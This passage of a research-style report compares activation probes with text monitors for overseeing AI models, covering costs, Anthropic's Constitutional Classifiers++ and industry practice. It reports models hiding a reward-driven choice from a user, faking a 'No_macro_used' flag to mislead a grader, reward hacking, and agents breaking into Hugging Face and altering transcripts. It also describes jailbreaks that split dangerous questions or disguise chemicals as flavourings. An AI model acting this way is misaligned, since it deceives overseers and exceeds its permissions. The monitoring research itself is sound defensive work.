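The odd-number experiment described earlier goes further because the researchers changed a specific internal reading and checked how this affected the answer. A formula in Opus 4.6's instructions rewarded even numbers. Although the user wanted an odd number, the model almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. Without the formula, it always gave an odd number. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' descriptions of the model's activations indicated that they encoded the reward, a suspicion that this was a test, and a still unresolved choice between odd and even.

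Steering with a description edited from "reward" to "penalty" made odd answers more common. The researchers averaged the steering direction over five descriptions and repeated the procedure ten times with new descriptions. Every reply was still a number, so the change was not caused by the model breaking down.

A reader could have guessed the cause from the full transcript, which contains the formula, the request and the even answer. Removing the formula and running the model again would have confirmed the guess. The intervention adds evidence about what happened between the formula and the answer. The model seems to have represented even numbers as rewarded, and that representation influenced its choice. The transcript is enough for a monitor that only has to detect that the model disobeyed the user.

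The same is true of a case from the training of Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model. The model was told not to use macros but used one anyway, and added a variable called "No_macro_used" with the value "True". Anyone reading the script could see the contradiction. The descriptions suggested that the model meant to mislead whatever was grading the task, a motive it had not written down.

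Karvonen and colleagues doubt that descriptions were needed to find the causes in Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' published case studies. In each case, including the replies in Russian, the faulty calculator, the planned rhyme and the memorised area of a triangle, Claude Opus could propose the cause from an account of the behaviour alone. But a proposed cause still has to be confirmed, and the descriptions pointed the researchers to evidence that settled some of these cases, such as the mismatched training data behind the Russian replies.

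### When is the transcript enough?

The transcript is usually enough when a monitor is meant to detect a property of the input. The clearest example is whether a tool result contains an inserted instruction. Dong and colleagues' probe for Qwen3-8B could detect such instructions even in transcripts from other models.

When the cause of a behaviour is in the prompt, the text is also a good starting point. Editing the suspected cause and running the model again is better than either kind of monitor, because it tests the cause directly. Activations become more valuable when this experiment isn't possible, or when the model's decision is so close that rewording the prompt could change it.

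The transcript may give no clue to what a particular model knows. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, trained probes to predict from a question alone whether a model would answer it correctly. Some probes used the model's own activations, and others used those of a different model given the same question. On the full test sets, the other model's activations usually worked about as well.

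This could be because the models succeeded or failed together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions. A probe that perfectly predicted one model's successes on the factual questions would also be right about the other model on about 80% of them, without any information about that model's memory. Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked separately at the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong.

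On these, a model's own activations gave an advantage of about 5% for factual questions in all nine comparisons, but no consistent advantage for mathematics. Two models may have memorised different facts, and a reader can't tell from the question which of them knows the answer. The difficulty of a mathematics problem may be easier to judge without the model's own activations. The advantage on factual questions grew from the early and middle layers onwards, which fits with the model retrieving something from its own memory.

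The transcript is also not enough when a model has an answer but hasn't written it yet, as happens with DeepSeek-R1 on many easy questions, or when its written reasoning is about something else, as GPT-6 Astra's was in the "masked man" example.

The most important case is a motive that a model learned in training and conceals. Descriptions of activations helped agents find such a motive in the audit of the Claude Haiku 3.5 model that exploited flaws in its scoring system. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that hidden quirks are easier to investigate than the ordinary behaviours in their tests because training a quirk into a model tends to leave concepts in its activations that appear nowhere in the prompt. An investigator can therefore look for whatever seems out of place. The cause of an ordinary behaviour is usually in the prompt, so it doesn't stand out.

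In that audit, as in Li and colleagues' tests, some of what the verbaliser wrote may have come from its own memory. The model under investigation had learned about the flaws from documents describing an invented Oxford study, and some of the verbaliser's descriptions named the study. The verbaliser's training text included none of those documents, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had started the verbaliser as a copy of the model, so it already had some knowledge of the study. Repeating the audit with a verbaliser built from a model that had never seen the documents would help to separate the verbaliser's memory from information in the activations.

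## How do developers use these monitors, and at what cost?

Even when a text monitor could find the same evidence in the transcript, a developer may prefer a probe because it takes much less computation. A text monitor has to process the whole conversation through all of its own layers, while a probe only adds a weighted sum of activations that the monitored model has already computed to write its reply.

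Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, estimate the difference. Suppose a linear probe reads all 46 layers of a model whose activations have 4,096 numbers each. It needs one multiplication and one addition for each number:

2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token

A text monitor needs about two operations per token for each of its parameters, so even a small one with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token. That is about 21,000 times as many as the probe needs, and about a million times as many as a probe that read only one of the 46 layers would need.

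### High-stakes conversations

McKenzie and colleagues also estimate a roughly million-fold saving in compute for their single-layer probe, which detects high-stakes conversations. They trained it only on synthetic conversations, then tested it on six collections from other sources. Five contain real text, including medical notes, conversations about mental health and attempts to provoke harmful replies, and the sixth contains synthetic text on tool use. The probe's average AUROC was above 0.91.

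In the NeurIPS 2025 version of their study, McKenzie and colleagues describe this performance as comparable to that of medium-sized text monitors. The probe had a higher AUROC than Gemma-3-12B and a prompted Llama-3.1-8B, but a lower one than prompted models with 27 and 70 billion parameters and a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained for the task. But when false alarms were held at 1%, even the prompted Llama-3.1-8B caught more high-stakes conversations than the probe.

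A developer can improve such a probe with a few labelled examples from its own traffic. Adding 32 of them to the training data helped noticeably, and with more examples the probe outperformed the prompted 70-billion-parameter model. McKenzie and colleagues did not give the text monitors the same extra training, so it is unclear which would have improved more.

Some of the probe's mistakes were crude. It flagged a message about leaving through an emergency exit to collect a food delivery, and stopped flagging it when the researchers deleted the word "emergency". A dangerous request scored lower when it followed a request for a three-day itinerary in Barcelona. A text monitor might handle both cases better, which is a reason to use one alongside the probe.

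### Reading everything, then reading what was flagged

In a two-stage system, a probe reads every interaction and a text monitor reads only those the probe flags. In the earlier example of a million interactions, the probe flagged 10,089, or about 1%, so the text monitor would cost about a hundredth as much as if it read them all.

If the text monitor were equally accurate and made independent mistakes, the two stages together would catch 81 of the 100 bad interactions. The text monitor alone would catch 90, but the two-stage system costs less and avoids nearly all the false alarms.

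The text monitor never reads the ten bad interactions that the probe missed, so even a perfect one could catch at most 90. A developer can lower the probe's threshold so that it misses fewer. Suppose the probe then catches 98 bad interactions and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. The text monitor now reads about 50,000 interactions, and the system catches 88 bad ones with about 500 false alarms.

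McKenzie and colleagues chose conversations for the second stage differently. They ranked the conversations by the probe's score and sent those closest to the median to the text monitor, to use the extra computation where the probe was least certain. For those conversations, they averaged the two monitors' scores. With the specially trained Llama-3.1-8B as the second stage, sending it 40% of the conversations gave about the same AUROC as using that model alone on all of them.

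That selection rule suits the test data, in which half of the conversations were high-stakes, so the median score fell near the boundary between the two groups. It would work badly when the target is rare. If 100 of a million conversations are bad, the median is the 500,000th score, and almost every conversation near it is harmless. A developer would need to select conversations near the top of the ranking instead.

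### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++

Cunningham and colleagues describe a two-stage system that Anthropic built to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It replaced a design from *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), in which one text classifier checked the user's prompt and another checked the model's reply. Both were trained on synthetic examples based on a "constitution", a written description of harmful and permitted content.

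Attackers found ways around classifiers that read the prompt and the reply separately. They could split a dangerous question across the functions of a program and ask the model to reassemble it, or have the model refer to chemicals as food flavourings so that the reply looked harmless on its own. Anthropic therefore switched to a classifier that reads the prompt and reply together, which made attacks harder but raised the cost of monitoring by 50%.

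The next version used a small text classifier to read everything and a larger one to read about 10% of the traffic. The cost of such a system is roughly

cost = c₁ + f × c₂

where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of running the first and second stages on all traffic, and f is the share that reaches the second stage. The small classifier cost about a third as much as the large one. With c₂ set to 1, the total was 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43, and the first stage accounted for about 77% of it. A probe makes c₁ almost zero. It passed on 5.5% of the traffic, so the total fell to about 0.055, roughly an eighth of the previous cost.

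The probe has to score a reply while the model is still writing it, so that the system can stop a harmful one partway through. But its training labels apply to whole exchanges. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph, and only one goes on to give dangerous instructions. Ordinary training would label that paragraph harmful in one case and harmless in the other, and so push its score towards 0.5.

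To avoid this, Cunningham and colleagues average the probe's raw scores over 16 consecutive tokens and call the result z(t). They then weight each position's share of the training penalty by

w(t) = exp(z(t)) / sum of exp(z(s)) over all positions s

If z is −4 in the harmless paragraph and 3 in the dangerous part, the weights for one position in each are about 0.001 and 0.999. The harmless paragraph adds almost nothing to the penalty, so the probe can keep scoring it as harmless. In an exchange that is harmless throughout, a confident false alarm gets most of the weight, so training strongly discourages such errors. Averaging and weighting each reduced the share of attacks the probe missed, and using both reduced it most.

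When the probe's score passes a threshold, a text classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's, so the classifier's score doesn't simply replace the probe's. On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from attackers, the probe and the classifier agreed less than two text classifiers did. This suggests that they make partly different mistakes, though it falls short of the independence assumed in the million-interaction example.

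The table compares the four systems. A serious jailbreak here is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Monitoring cost (old design = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found | Attack attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
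| Small text classifier, then large one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then text classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system costs about 40 times less to run than the single exchange classifier. The probe cut the cost by a factor of about eight. The rest of the saving came earlier, from splitting the work between two text classifiers, using newer models and making the software more efficient.

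The evidence that the probe also improved security is weaker. If the final system were as vulnerable as the one before it, 198,000 attempts would produce about 1.7 serious jailbreaks on average, and one or none nearly half the time. The systems also protected different Claude models. Still, attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a method that got detailed answers to all eight questions, so the large saving came with no obvious loss of protection.

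The 0.05% refusal rate comes from running the system in the background on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic during December 2025. Out of a million queries, it would send about 55,000 to the text classifier and refuse 500. Cunningham and colleagues compare this rate with the 0.38% reported for the original system in 2025, but the two versions without a probe refused slightly fewer queries than the version with one. In an earlier test, their probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the text classifiers did. None of these rates measures how many harmful exchanges went undetected in real traffic.

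### Getting at the activations

A developer needs access to a model's activations to run a probe on it. Companies that use a closed model through its public interface receive only text, so they depend on the model's developer to run probes. They can instead run the transcript through an open model and probe that, as Dong and colleagues did to detect inserted instructions, but this can't recover information found only in the original model's activations.

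With open models, anyone with enough hardware can build a monitor. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, tested three open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) on three sets of agent tasks and found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs. It also reports that the probes caught cases that monitors reading the models' reasoning missed. When cheating is this common, false alarms are much less of a problem than in the million-interaction example.

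Even for developers with access, extracting the activations can slow a service down. The software that runs language models fuses operations, reuses memory quickly and avoids interruptions from the server's main processor. Standard tools for reading activations interfere with all three. The activations also take up a lot of space. At two bytes per number, those in the 46-layer example take up about 377 kilobytes per token, so a conversation of 100,000 tokens would produce about 38 gigabytes.

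*Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes software built to reduce this disruption. It copies the chosen activations into a separate area of the graphics processor's memory and lets the model continue while the main processor collects the copies in the background. The software added 0.4% to 6.8% to the running time when the model processed requests in bulk, and about 6% on average when it served them live under moderate load. It reduced the added delay by a factor of 2 to 15 compared with existing tools.

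These figures are for exporting activations in general. A probe that runs on the graphics processor sends out only a score, which should add less overhead. Still, the figures show that accessing activations can add overhead even when the probe's arithmetic adds almost none.

If the model produces activations faster than the server can collect them, the operator can either slow the model down or stop recording some requests. For a safety monitor, dropping a request has the same effect as the first stage missing it, because no later stage checks it. Copying activations can also change the model's output, depending on where the software copies them. In tests on a small Qwen model, copying the residual stream left the output bit-for-bit identical, while copying some values inside the attention step changed it slightly at low precision.

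A developer investigating an incident may not need stored activations. Oldfield and colleagues found that running the exact transcript through the model again works almost as well. That requires an accurate transcript and a model that is still available, and investigators may have neither. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Unread, Not Unreadable*, a personal blog post about the official reports, Henry (2026) notes that METR investigators could not query the main model involved, and that OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. METR also found that the agents had successfully made small alterations in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

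According to Henry, neither METR's 91-page report nor OpenAI's 51-page one contains the word "activation". Someone may still have examined the model's internals, but the public record is based on what the agents wrote and did. OpenAI concluded that its current system for monitoring written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in if it had been running.

### What developers use and what they plan

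Developers usually choose text monitors for AI agents. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues say in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that language models now commonly review an agent's actions, its reasoning or both. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by their employer, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), also describes this practice as typical.

The institute tests models before their release and is concerned that this kind of oversight is becoming less dependable. Taylor and colleagues report that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), published the same day, defines monitorability broadly, as how well people can tell what a system is doing from its actions, outputs and other available evidence. It cautions that many monitoring techniques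 are new and their limits are poorly understood.

Some developers already use activation probes in their systems. Anthropic built one for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Kramár and colleagues' findings informed a live deployment for Gemini, and OpenAI has described probes as the bottom layer of its internal monitoring. The Claude and Gemini probes look for dangerous requests or content, which a reader could usually find in the text, so their main advantage is lower cost. OpenAI's system is meant to detect misconduct by the model itself. At Anthropic, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used activation verbalisers differently, to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release.

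Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith, Nanda and colleagues, 2025) that it had moved from trying to reverse-engineer models completely to solving practical safety problems, with measurable tests of progress. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, said in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised tests was one influence on his thinking. Henry quotes the team as saying that most existing techniques struggle with the behaviours that now matter most, which involve large models, complex environments and long chains of reasoning.

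Over the past year, Anthropic's interpretability team has also shifted towards work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One focus is monitoring misaligned behaviour that a model does not put into words. Anthropic's testing found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and Lindsey says this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read activations.
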